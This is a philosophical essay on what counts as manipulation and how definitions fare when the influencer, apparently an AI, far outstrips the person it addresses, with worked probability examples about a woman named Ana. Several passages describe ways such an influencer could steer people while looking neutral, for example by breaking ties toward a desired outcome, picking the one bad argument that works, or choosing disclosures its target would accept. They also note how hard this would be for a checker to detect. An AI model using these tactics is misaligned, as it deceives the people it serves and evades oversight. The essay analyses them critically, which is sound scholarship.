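Ana's message about the job abroad had four sentences, all true. Suppose that three orderings of them would keep her at home with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The first ends with her father's health, the second with the length of the contract, and the third with the remark that the job is a good one.

Three people know these figures, and all of them would like Ana to stay. Lars draws lots to decide which version to send, Clare sends the version she thinks is clearest, and Paul sends the 0.9 version because it is the most likely to keep Ana at home. Suppose that Lars draws the 0.9 version and that Clare also finds it the clearest. All three then send Ana the same words, and all three foresee and welcome the same likely effect, but only Paul chose the words because of that effect.

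We can check this by imagining that the three orderings affected Ana differently. If the version ending with her father had only a 0.1 probability of keeping her at home, Clare would still send it and Lars would still draw lots, but Paul would switch to another. Averaged over the six ways of assigning the three probabilities to the three orderings, Lars and Clare each have a 0.5 chance of keeping Ana at home, and Paul has a 0.9 chance.

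Some definitions of intention do not capture this difference. Under a basic definition from Henry Ashton, which Carroll and colleagues cite, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. If Ana's staying is good for all three senders, and they can find out what she decides, then all three intend it, including Lars, who drew lots. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner require, roughly, that the agent had other options and that none of them was better by the agent's own standards. If all Lars wants is for Ana to stay, his lucky draw meets that requirement too.

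These definitions may work well for ordinary agents, who foresee only some of the effects of what they do. But combined with the view that intended influence is manipulation, Ashton's definition would supply the premise the parity argument needs, because a very able influencer with any preference about what people do would intend every welcome effect of everything it told them. Carroll and colleagues mention another test that avoids this result, based on a definition of agents by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. The test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects, as Paul would but Lars and Clare wouldn't.

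Now suppose that Paul is less able. He identifies the most effective ordering with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. His chance of keeping Ana at home is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.6p. If he is only guessing, p is 1/3 and he does no better than Lars. If p is 0.9, his chance is 0.84. His aim is the same whatever his ability, so an account based on aims gives the same verdict on an inept Paul as on a brilliant one, or at least the verdict that the inept Paul is trying to manipulate her. The account from Pepp and her colleagues can distinguish them, because when Paul is only guessing, an ordering's tendency to sway Ana doesn't help explain why he chose it. Their account therefore depends on ability, but only because what works can't explain an influencer's choices unless the influencer has some idea of what works.

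Manipulation must involve more than choosing a message for its effect, because a barrister also chooses the argument most likely to convince the jury. How the message achieves its effect also matters, and accounts of manipulation disagree about which ways are objectionable. But choosing for effect does distinguish Paul from Clare, who foresees just as much as he does.

A clever Paul could make himself look like Clare. Four sentences can be ordered in 24 ways, and several may be equally clear. If Paul always sends one of the clearest orderings but breaks ties in favour of whichever will keep Ana at home, he can truthfully say that nothing he sent could have been clearer. An observer can't detect this from one message but could from many. With three equally clear options each time, a sender who ignored the effect would choose the most effective one about a third of the time, while Paul would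 always choose it. But the observer would have to know which option was the most effective, and that may take someone nearly as able as Paul. Manipulation by very able influencers is therefore hard to prove, though this doesn't mean that they are all manipulators. Clare can remove the suspicion by choosing at random whenever there is a tie.

### Indifference to what people end up wanting

Some people hope to build AI systems that are more like Lars or Clare, and that inform people without optimising for what those people end up wanting. Byrnes, who objected that good explaining already involves some steering, would prefer an AI that behaves like a disagreeable nerd and keeps trying to correct people. It would nominally aim only to change their beliefs, but he doubts that we can separate people's beliefs from their desires.

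Clare's case suggests an answer to him. She cares whether Ana understands the message, and she knows that understanding it will affect what Ana wants. But if Ana misreads three years as thirteen and decides to stay for that reason, Clare corrects her even though the mistake suits her, while Paul, whom it also suits, leaves it alone. An AI could similarly try hard to be understood without aiming for any particular decision. One of Byrnes's commenters suggested something close to this, that an AI should optimise for influencing beliefs only in certain permitted ways, often with a short horizon. The short horizon helps because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a recommender system can't get someone addicted in a single step but might do so over many.

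Carroll and colleagues also describe a way to build in this indifference. Designers could have a system plan with a deliberately false model of the world, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of a user's state, such as their preferences. The system then can't choose a message for its effect on those preferences. This removes foresight, but the system could still change people's preferences by accident. If beliefs were among the protected states, the system also couldn't plan to clear up anyone's confusion, so it wouldn't behave like Byrnes's nerd.

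Another commenter raised the more awkward objection that a sincere conspiracy theorist who wants you to understand the conspiracy behaves just like the nerd, and their aims don't distinguish them either. If manipulation depends on the influencer's aims, the conspiracy theorist is mistaken but isn't manipulating anyone, much as Noggle says of his sincere racist. That seems acceptable for a neighbour with odd theories, but less comfortable for an AI that could persuade millions of people of its own mistakes.

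### The perfect predictor

Philosophers of free will have discussed an influencer with unlimited foresight. They usually use "manipulation" to mean a wholesale redesign of someone's mind. Noggle distinguishes this from ordinary tactics like Irving's and says few people have explored how the two are connected. A much-discussed example of such an influencer appears in Alfred Mele's zygote argument. Danny finds a wallet containing $500 and its owner's ID, thinks it over, and keeps the money. He lives in a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Manny lives exactly the same life, but the goddess Diana planned for him to keep the money. Thirty years earlier, she worked out which arrangement of atoms would grow into a man who would do so on that day, and she made the zygote accordingly.

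According to the argument, Manny isn't free or morally responsible when he keeps the money, because of how Diana designed him. Danny doesn't differ from him in any way that matters to freedom, so neither Danny nor anyone else in a deterministic universe is free.

Before applying this to Ana, we should ask whether Diana's foresight is what makes Manny seem unfree. Some defenders of arguments like Mele's replace the manipulator with a machine or force field that arises by chance. If Manny seems just as unfree in that case, he seems unfree because of causes outside his control, and the manipulator's ability is irrelevant. Other philosophers think that being subject to another agent's will matters in itself, so they have reason to judge the force field case differently from Diana's. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) surveys their views and the challenges they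 face.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that Manny does differ from Danny, in a way that depends on Diana's ability. As Tierney and Glick explain in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, one thing causes another, on this account, if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. Both men's decisions cause their thefts in this sense. But a cause is the source of an act only if no other cause has a stronger connection with it. One connection is stronger than another if it holds under a wider range of changes to the cause and in a wider range of circumstances. Danny would have left the money alone if a police officer had suddenly appeared, and so would Manny, considered apart from Diana. But Diana could have allowed for the officer by carrying out her plan slightly differently, and the theft would still have happened. Her decision is therefore the source of Manny's theft, while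 Danny is the source of his own.

On Deery and Nahmias's view, the influencer's control grows with her ability. They accept that if Diana's decision weren't the cause most strongly connected with the theft, Manny would be in the same position as Danny and could be responsible. This would probably be the case if Diana couldn't ensure the theft.

Similarly, suppose the employer raises the salary, so that the three orderings would now keep Ana at home with probability 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Clare still sends the clearest one, and her chance of keeping Ana at home falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Paul switches, and his chance falls only to 0.8. If he couldn't foresee the effect of the raise, he would have sent the old version and done no better than Clare. Clare can foresee the effect as well as he can, but she doesn't change her message to keep Ana at home. So ability increases control only for an influencer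 who uses it to maintain a particular outcome. Foresight alone also matters less than design to some participants in the free will debate. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, note that Mele and Derk Pereboom, another leading defender of manipulation arguments, don't think that merely predicting an act threatens freedom in the way that designing the agent does.

That later paper also argues that nobody in a universe like ours could be Diana, even if determinism is true. Suppose you set up 5,000 dominoes so that the last one will hit a switch after 500 seconds and light up a New Year sign at midnight. Just as you push the first domino, radiation from a solar flare leaves the sun. It arrives 500 seconds later and disables the switch. Because no information travels faster than light, you couldn't have known about the flare when you started, however much you knew about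 everything that had already reached you. Certainty about the distant future is therefore impossible. But this hardly affects the parity argument, which still works if the influencer is right 99 times in 100 about how Ana will answer a message this evening.

Tierney and Glick also argue that the two measures of strength can conflict. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin could carry out the murder in many ways, so the murder corresponds to a wider range of possible decisions by the assassin than by the boss. But the boss's decision would lead to the murder in a wider range of circumstances, since he could always hire someone else. If a source must rank first on both measures, neither the boss nor the assassin is the source, so neither is responsible, which is absurd. If ranking first on stability alone is enough, a pothole might be the source of a crash that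 a culpably distracted driver helped to cause, and the driver would escape blame.

They also consider treating each cause as a source to some degree, depending on how strongly it is itself connected with the act. This handles the boss and the assassin well, but Deery and Nahmias would lose their reply to Mele. On this account, Manny's decision has the same connection with his theft as Danny's has with his, so the two men are equally responsible, and Diana is a further and stronger source. Similarly, Paul can gain control over whether Ana stays without reducing hers. A parity argument based on control would need a rule that shares of control add up to a fixed total, so that more for Paul meant less for Ana. Tierney and Glick note that a similar rule for responsibility would go against much of the philosophical literature, including Michael Zimmerman's argument that several people can each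 be fully responsible for what they do together.

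## Bypassing reason and hidden influence

The natural way to distinguish the barrister from Paul is that the barrister appeals to the jurors' reason, while Paul gets around Ana's. Many writers hold that manipulation "bypasses" rational deliberation. Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they often leave it unclear whether this is a definition or only a comment on how manipulation works. As a definition, it could mean that the target doesn't reason at all, or that she reasons without noticing what is influencing her. The two readings have quite different implications when the influencer becomes more able.

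### Influence without deliberation

On the strict reading, an influence is manipulative if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message appears too briefly for anyone to notice but leads viewers to buy a Coke. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, as popularly imagined, would work similarly. The real techniques are almost certainly far weaker than their reputation, but this doesn't affect the definition as long as we agree that they would be manipulative if they worked.

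Eric Cave has described a less exotic kind, which he calls motive manipulation. It works on motives people aren't conscious of having, as distinct from their concerns, which are the things they consciously favour. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, retells Cave's example of a man who has grudgingly agreed to go to a play. Halfway to the theatre he triggers his companion's compulsion to check the stove, she turns back, and they miss the opening. Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works like this, but someone defending the strict reading could add such cases to the list.

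For the fixed-message test, suppose three men in this position each mention that a neighbour has bought a new stove. One knows about his companion's compulsion and is almost certain what she will do. Another has a vague idea that talk of kitchens makes her anxious. The last would love to miss the play but is only making conversation. Each time, the remark sends her home without her weighing anything, so all three cases count the same under the strict reading. Requiring that a manipulator use the compulsion on purpose would clear the man making conversation, but only because he had no plan, and the way the remark worked on her would be irrelevant.

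In the high-ability test, an influencer that understood the brain much better than anyone does now might find a rhythm of syllables that influences people without their awareness, which subliminal advertising never managed to do. It would have many more ways to manipulate people. But if it told Ana that the contract runs for three years and she took this into account, it would not be manipulating her. So the strict reading does not count everything such an influencer does to influence people as manipulation.

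The disadvantage is that it misses most of what we call manipulation. Noggle points out that none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's deliberation. When he sulks, she can consider whether his mood is worth putting up with, and when he exaggerates the drawbacks of her plan, she thinks about those drawbacks. Ana also thought about the four sentences she read.

### When the influencer relies on the target's reasoning

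In Gorin's main counterexample, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical that God exists. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters, but he hasn't bypassed their reason. He expects them to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him. He wouldn't use the quotations if he thought the voters couldn't draw the inference.

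A defender of bypassing can claim instead that manipulators subvert reason even when they don't bypass it. Gorin considers several versions of this claim. One is that manipulators stir up states of mind that stop people thinking properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But some manipulators merely use a flaw that is already there. Gorin imagines a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient has at most six months to live and insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't going to kill her. The doctor doesn't intend to provide it, but he wants to avoid hurting her. Unlike the surgeon who quotes survival figures, he tells her that 10 percent of patients don't survive the treatment. She decides it is too risky and still thinks well of him.

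The doctor hasn't filled his patient with panic, so perhaps subverting reason just means stopping it from doing its job of serving the ends a person already has. This account covers the doctor but not James, who stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. James collects the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, accepts them, and kills himself.

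Jacques reasoned well, given what he already believed. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another using only good arguments. Klenk and Hancock (2019) similarly claim in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous. The election case supports Gorin less than it seems to, because Jones leaves the voters with a false belief about himself, and we could object to that alone. James's case avoids this problem but is more disputable, since some readers will say that he wronged his cousin terribly without manipulating him. Even so, his plan needed Jacques to think clearly, so it is hard to describe as bypassing reason.

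A much more capable influencer could plan Jacques's deliberation in detail. It might know which objection he would raise to the opening argument, which reply would satisfy him, and on which evening he would give in. The plan would still depend on his reasoning at every step, and would fail if he lost interest, even though his reasoning may seem a formality by then. The teacher of long division also foresees her pupil's mistakes, and he still does his own reasoning.

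An abler influencer should worry us because it can choose its arguments better. Suppose Ana is a careful reader who sees through 95 percent of bad arguments. Someone who sends her one bad argument for a false conclusion has a 5 percent chance of convincing her. But an influencer that can foresee her response to each of fifty bad arguments can send her one that will work, if there is one. If her mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the fifty would convince her is about 92 percent. Ana deliberates as carefully as ever, but the care that protects her well against ordinary people hardly protects her against this influencer.

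On the strict reading, this is not manipulation. That reading still distinguishes manipulative messages from legitimate ones at any level of ability, but an influencer this good at choosing arguments would never need to send a message that counts as manipulative.

### Influence the target cannot see

On the looser reading, the target may deliberate at length, but not about the influence. Ware's *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981) proposed an early version, in which the target doesn't know or doesn't understand how the manipulator is influencing her. Alan Strudler later described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". He offered this as a sufficient condition, not a complete account.

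In the most influential version, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware" of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision.

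Susser and colleagues reason that we are always under many influences but don't feel manipulated by most of them, because we can usually notice them, allow for them, and include them when we explain our own choices. Someone under a hidden influence can't do this, and if she finds out later she feels played. Susser and colleagues think this is a harm even when the manipulator means well and succeeds. For example, a person whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

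Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, but in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2021) he sets out a good theoretical argument for it. If someone sees an influence for what it is and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. This seems to leave no room for open manipulation, and requiring manipulation to be hidden avoids the problem.

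Whether a target could easily become aware of an influence depends on both the target and the influencer. If a father tells his four-year-old that she can't possibly get her shoes on before he counts to ten, she won't see through the trick, though her ten-year-old sister would. A cleverer father could use tricks that the ten-year-old couldn't see through either.

A case from Susser and colleagues shows what this means for the fixed-message test. They see little risk of manipulation in an online advertisement that gives a doctor's contact details to visitors to a health website. But they would condemn a psychiatrist whose advertisements appeared only to people he suspected of being depressed, at the times of day when they probably felt worst. Suppose a woman sees the psychiatrist's advertisement at three in the morning and books an appointment. On their account, he has manipulated her if he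 worked out from her browsing when she would be at her lowest, but not if he bought the space at random. Either way, she sees the same words at the same hour and does the same thing, and she couldn't easily discover the difference. The account is therefore ability-dependent, because a psychiatrist who couldn't work out when she felt worst would have no such targeting to conceal. This seems a reasonable result, since the two psychiatrists did different things.

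The high-ability test is a more serious problem. Suppose Ana asks a far abler influencer when the last train leaves. It answers "11.40" instead of "twenty to twelve" because it has worked out that she is slightly more likely to catch the train if she hears the time in that form. She doesn't know this and couldn't find it out. On Ware's version, she doesn't understand how the influencer has affected her, and the same would be true of almost everything it told her. If a lack of understanding is enough for manipulation, the account fails, because even telling Ana the train time counts as manipulation.

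Susser and colleagues have some protection against this. The train answer may not exploit a vulnerability, and they also require, with good reason, that the manipulator hide the influence intentionally. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at your operation. You may not notice her influence on you, but she isn't trying to conceal it and she isn't manipulating you. Likewise, an influencer that would happily explain why it chose "11.40" isn't hiding anything, even if Ana couldn't understand the explanation. The difference in their abilities makes a great deal obscure to her, but manipulation requires the influencer to try to keep it obscure.

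Strudler's "only because" gives the train answer further protection. Ana would still set off for the train if she knew why the influencer had put the time that way, so the answer doesn't rely on her ignorance. The message that ends with her father's health may well rely on it. If she knew that the sender had put him last so that she would dwell on him, she might reread the four sentences in a different order. Her ignorance has the same role whichever sender wrote to her, so Strudler's condition doesn't depend on ability. But his condition is only a sufficient one, so it can show that an influence is manipulative but not that it isn't. To conclude that the train answer isn't manipulative, we would have to treat the condition as necessary too, which he didn't do.

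Susser and colleagues also consider treating manipulation as a matter of degree, so that an influence is more manipulative the less its target understands it. This would bring back much of the parity argument. A specialist's advice would be more manipulative than the same advice from a neighbour, merely because the patient could reconstruct less of the reasoning behind it. Advice from a far abler influencer would be more manipulative still. It would be better to measure how much of the influence someone has concealed than how much the target fails to understand.

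### Disclosing the intention

If a very able influencer is hard to understand in every respect, we might ask only that it be open about what it wants. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, begins with cases such as a lobbying group whose marketing looks like a utility bill. He holds that manipulators use methods that "obscure and render deniable" their intentions.

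This move helps because an influencer's intention can be simple even when its means are not. An influencer may weigh ten thousand considerations in choosing its words and still have an aim that fits into one sentence. Ana can understand "I want you to stay" whoever says it, so the account no longer counts every remark as manipulative just because she can't follow the considerations behind it.

The hidden-influence account comes closer to counting nothing as manipulation, because an able influencer can disclose its intention and still get its way. Paul could begin his message by admitting that he would like Ana to stay. She would read on, and the message would still end with the sentence about her father. We might require him to disclose his tactic too, which would certainly spoil some messages. But suppose that only one message in five would still work after full disclosure. An influencer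 with twenty messages to choose from would then have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that worked, again assuming independence. An influencer with only one message would have a 20 percent chance, so disclosure would restrain it much more.

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, notes that a customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she is buying something isn't manipulating him. He cites Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deceptive where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. A very able adviser may owe us more openness than a customer does, so the same silence could be deceptive from the adviser but not from the customer. As with moralised definitions, though, that difference would come from the adviser's duties and not directly from its ability.

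### Would the target mind?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, describes manipulation as an attempt to influence people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". This phrase can't be meant strictly, because the document also tells Claude never to use persuasion techniques that exploit people's biases, and someone who falls for such a technique may be thinking hard at the time. Appeals to emotion are allowed if they are accurate and relevant. Since "illegitimate" needs explaining as much as "manipulation" does, the document adds a warning sign. Claude should be suspicious of influence it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects the person would be upset to learn about.

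Askell and colleagues' test is often loosely called a disclosure test, but it doesn't depend on whether the influence would still work once the person knew about it. If a friend lures you to a restaurant for your surprise party, the lure wouldn't work if you knew about it, but you wouldn't be upset to learn of it afterwards. A guilt trip may work even on someone who recognises and resents it. Cohen gives the example of open-label placebos, which accumulating evidence shows can help patients even when doctors tell them honestly that the pills are placebos. Cohen calls this a manipulation that survives complete honesty, but the patients have no obvious cause for complaint, so one might prefer not to call it manipulation in the sense that interests us. Whether the target would object seems a better guide than whether the influence would still work.

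Asking what would upset the target has its own weakness when the influencer is very able. Askell and colleagues call it a heuristic, and they expect questions about manipulation to become more pressing as AI systems gain stronger epistemic advantages over humans. An abler system should be better at foreseeing what would upset someone, which helps if it wants to avoid manipulating her. But if it wants to steer her, it can choose influences that she wouldn't mind learning about, as one commenter expected of the AI that liked pink ponies. So the heuristic depends on the influencer's good will. That dependence is reasonable in a rule for shaping an AI system's character, but it makes the heuristic a poor definition of manipulation.

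### A target who cannot follow the explanation

Disclosure can help only if the target understands it. Susser and colleagues doubt that notifying people does much to neutralise manipulation. People would need to know who is influencing them, how and why, but a notice short enough to read omits some of this, and a thorough one overwhelms them.

The difficulty gets worse when the influencer is far more capable, because the explanation is another message from the same source. Research on algorithmic transparency, or making visible the factors that influence an algorithm's output, has already raised this problem. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) recounts that he and Wang have both argued that the means of achieving such transparency can themselves be manipulative. He thinks the worry is sound but that others have explained it badly. He traces it to the influencer's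 indifference rather than to the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.

Suppose the influencer chose its message to Ana by weighing thousands of small facts about her. If she asks why it mentioned her father last, it could answer that people remember endings, that it thought his health mattered most, or that this order was the most likely to keep her at home. All three could be true. An influencer that wanted her to stay could give the reason that would make her most comfortable with staying. She would then know more about the message but would be no less under its influence. If she asks why it gave that reason, the influencer will choose that answer too.

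Few patients could follow the research behind a prescription. Askell and colleagues argue that it can be healthy to rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia whose claims we can't easily check, provided that the source is reliable and we would trust it less if it weren't. Disclosure might therefore work better if the influencer opened its records to someone able to follow them, such as an expert or another system with no interest in where Ana lives, rather than explaining itself to Ana alone. Ana would then need to understand only whether the checker was trustworthy. The checker might have to be nearly as able as the influencer, and the arrangement wouldn't tell us what manipulation is. But it would let Ana find out about hidden influence without having to detect it herself, so "couldn't easily become aware" would no longer be true of her just because she was the less able party.

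### Manipulation in the open

The oldest objection to hidden-influence accounts is that much manipulation isn't hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone does it openly, and people being guilt-tripped usually know exactly what the other person wants. Whitfield replies that the manipulator needs only plausible deniability, but Noggle doubts that a nagger must be able to plausibly deny wanting anything for the nagging to work or to count as manipulation.

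Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator was trying to be covert and failed. They allow that we may call someone manipulative for often attempting this, but hold that, strictly speaking, she has manipulated her target only if the target didn't notice. On this view, a smooth influencer would manipulate people where a clumsy one would only try to. The view also seems wrong about the examples. Cohen describes a mother who objects to some trifling matter that is none of her business by asking how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees through this at once, but it works anyway, as it usually does when it comes from her mother, and nothing suggests that the mother hoped to go unnoticed.

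Bělohrad instead classes open cases as coercion, presumably on the grounds that if you can see what someone is doing and still can't resist, she must be forcing you. Cohen replies that if open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful spouse could escape all blame by showing that the other person had seduced him openly. Drug companies often hire attractive sales representatives to charm doctors into prescribing their products. The doctors know what the charm is for and it still works on them, but it would be absurd to say that anyone had coerced them. Cohen adds that knowing about an influence normally gives us more control over our response, so if open seduction were coercive, hidden seduction should be even more so, and hardly anything would be left to count as manipulation.

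These replies also weaken the dilemma that made hiddenness look necessary. The daughter neither endorses her mother's guilt trip nor acts under compulsion. She could refuse but would rather not have to, and she gives in. Most people have been in this position and readily call it manipulation.

The open cases seem everyday, but they matter more than that suggests when the influencer is very able. An influencer that had to hide would risk being caught, but one that knew which open appeals Ana can't shrug off could tell her what it was doing and do it anyway, and disclosure would not stop it. Cohen borrows an example from Anne Barnhill that shows why. You and your partner are discussing whether to take the family camping, which you don't want to do. Your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go, and they cheer. You know exactly what has happened, and you also judge, correctly,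 that it is now better to go than to disappoint them.

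## Non-rational influence and failure to track reasons

The mother's guilt trip and the sales representative's charm work on people who can see what is going on and are still deliberating. A broader view covers these cases by holding that manipulators bring non-rational factors into someone's deliberation, meaning influences on the decision that don't count as reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this view with the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

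If rational persuasion works through reasons, manipulation plausibly works through something else, as do many innocent influences. A photograph of a diseased lung may get a smoker to quit even though he already knew what smoking does. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule invites us to imagine being on the receiving end, and often the feeling this produces changes our minds. An applicant who wears a good suit to an interview hopes to make an impression, though wearing it that day is hardly evidence of what she is usually like.

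A defender of the broad view could accept that all three are manipulation in a neutral sense, but not wrong. We would then need to know what separates them from the wrongful kinds, which is much the same question again. The defender could also widen the idea of reason so that an emotion can be a response to reasons. This seems right about the smoker, whose fear fits the facts, but it doesn't tell us which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is what we wanted a definition for.

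### Tone, order and timing

These counterexamples involve ordinary influencers. A very able influencer makes the difficulty more general, because every message has features that aren't reasons, such as the tone of a spoken sentence, the order of a list, or the time of day a letter arrives.

A sender could put the four true sentences that Ana gets about the job abroad in 24 orders, write them in five tones, and send them at any hour of the day, which makes 2,880 versions. Suppose the chance of keeping her at home ranges evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. A sender who can't tell which versions work better will average 0.5, while one who can tell perfectly will get 0.7. Ana has the same reasons in every version, so non-rational factors account for the whole difference.

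If the mere presence of such factors made a message manipulative, the sender's ability would be irrelevant, and the broad view would pass the fixed-message test. But it would also count people who have never thought about their tone as manipulators. Its defenders would do better to say that manipulators use non-rational factors deliberately. Most ordinary senders would then usually not count as manipulators, but ability would matter, because a sender can't deliberately use the hour without some idea of how it affects Ana.

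On the broad view, an influencer in the high-ability test that chose every one of these features for effect would be manipulating Ana with everything it sent. Some choice of framing is inevitable, but choosing it for its effect on her decision isn't, as Clare showed when she sent the clearest version and ignored what Ana would do. This doesn't save the broad view from collapse, because clarity is also an effect of tone and order. A teacher slows down at the hard step of a proof so that her pupil will follow it. Her slowness isn't evidence for the theorem, and she uses it on purpose, so on the broad view she is manipulating him, just as Clare is manipulating Ana. An influencer able to make all its choices this way would manipulate everyone it spoke to, whether it wanted them to understand or to buy something.

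Cass Sunstein's definition avoids some of this by allowing for degrees. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that many influences that aren't meant to engage deliberation aren't manipulative, and that we often have good reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings. If you shout at a cyclist to stop before a lorry hits her, you don't want her to reflect. Sunstein can answer that a shout engages her capacity to deliberate as much as the situation allows, which is sufficient. But then the definition depends largely on what counts as sufficient, and that seems to depend on whether the shout helps her respond to the lorry.

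### Affecting deliberation for the worse

Raz's word "perverts" suggests that something has gone wrong with the target's thinking, which "non-rational" does not. Jason Hanna's account includes this idea. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse".

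This handles the teacher case and gives a more discriminating answer about the lung photograph. Suppose a smoker thinks he has a 1 in 20 chance of serious illness when it is really 1 in 4, and the photograph moves his estimate to 1 in 5, which is nearly right. Another smoker with the same risk correctly estimates it at 1 in 4, until the photograph frightens her into thinking it is 1 in 2. The photograph has improved his deliberation and damaged hers, so on Hanna's account the health ministry might be manipulating her without manipulating him. Hanna's standard is objective, so it makes no difference how frightened the ministry thinks smokers ought to be.

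A ministry that could predict each smoker's reaction could do better by showing the photograph only to people whose estimates were too low. Hanna's account therefore passes the high-ability test, since an influencer that has mastered every non-rational means can still use them to help people think. The influencer's ability affects the verdict on a fixed message only through the word "intentional", because a sender who doesn't know that the hour matters isn't intentionally using it.

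It is harder to say what baseline "worse" refers to. Suppose that Ana would have tossed a coin about the job if nobody had written to her. A message that tells her how long the contract runs, and also scares her a little about foreign hospitals, leaves her deliberating better than she would have alone, but worse than if she had received the same facts without the scare. If we compare the message with silence, an able influencer can include enough useful information to improve her deliberation overall and steer her with the rest. If we compare it with the best message the influencer could have sent, the standard rises with ability, and a remark that is blameless from a neighbour could be manipulative from an influencer that knew how to put it better. The fairest baseline seems to be the same facts without the device, here the scare, because it holds the neighbour and the able influencer to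 the same standard.

Hanna's condition also covers only non-rational means. James used nothing but powerful arguments to bring his cousin Jacques to despair, so he would escape.

### Influence that tracks reasons

Moti Gorin, who devised the James example, instead describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that the target's rationality can stay intact throughout. Influence tracks reasons when it would have been different if the reasons had been different. James gave Jacques good arguments only because they were likely to get James the inheritance. Presumably he would have used bad ones if those had been more likely to work.

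Because the failure to track reasons must be deliberate, honest mistakes don't count as manipulation. A neighbour who misreads the timetable and sends Ana out for a train that has already left has failed to track the reasons, but he was trying to. More ability would have helped him, because an influencer can track only the reasons it can detect. A much abler influencer can detect more reasons and has less excuse for ignoring them, so the high-ability test gives a clear result. One very able adviser would tell Ana something else if the job were a bad one, and another would tell her the same thing anyway. Only the second is a manipulator. In the fixed-message test, the two advisers send identical words but differ in how they chose them. An inept adviser with the second adviser's attitude is also a manipulator.

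The account also applies to the partner who asked the children whether they wanted to go camping. The children's hopes gave you a real reason to go, and you responded to it sensibly, but your partner had created that reason. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, distinguish giving someone a reason from creating one, and for this purpose they count threats, bribes and incentives as creating reasons. Your partner would have asked the children even if the campsite had been a swamp, so the question didn't track any reasons for going that existed beforehand.

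This proves too much. An employer who raises the salary to get Ana to accept also creates a reason, and would do so whether or not the job suited her, but we don't usually call that manipulation. Perhaps the difference is that the employer presents the money as an inducement that Ana can weigh and decline, while the children's disappointment was set up to make declining painful. That sounds plausible, but it appeals to pressure, which failure to track reasons doesn't capture.

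The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this approach hard to evaluate until someone says which reasons are meant, since philosophers separate objective reasons from subjective ones, and moral from prudential, among many other kinds. Objectively, the illness of Ana's father is a weaker reason for her to stay than it seems, because a neighbour looks in every day. Subjectively it is a strong one, since she doesn't know about the neighbour. An influencer that tracks her subjective reasons will press the point about her father, and one that tracks her objective reasons will mention the neighbour. The objective reading looks better for an influencer that knows more than she does, because otherwise it could leave all her mistakes in place and claim to be respecting her reasons. But the objective reading gives the influencer considerable authority over what her reasons are, and on moral questions,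 such as what a daughter owes her father, knowing more facts may not settle the matter.

### How much an argument is worth

We can quantify tracking for beliefs. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the company she would be joining is in financial trouble, and then hears a convincing case that it is. She can't check the evidence herself, so how convinced she should be depends on how often she would hear a case like this if the company weren't in trouble.

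An ordinary arguer who wants her to believe the claim can make a convincing case for it 80 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. Of 1,000 claims like this one, 300 are true, and he makes a convincing case for 240 of them. He also makes a convincing case for 140 of the 700 false ones. So 240 of his 380 convincing cases are for true claims, and hearing one should raise her credence from 0.3 to about 0.63.

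A second arguer is so able that it can make almost any claim convincing, succeeding with 99 percent of true claims and 98 percent of false ones. It makes 297 convincing cases for true claims and 686 for false ones. Her credence should stay at about 0.30, because a convincing case from this arguer is almost no evidence that the claim is true. A third arguer has the same ability but aims to argue only for what it knows to be true, and mistakenly makes convincing cases for 2 percent of false claims. It makes 297 convincing cases for true claims and only 14 for false ones, so her credence should rise to about 0.95.

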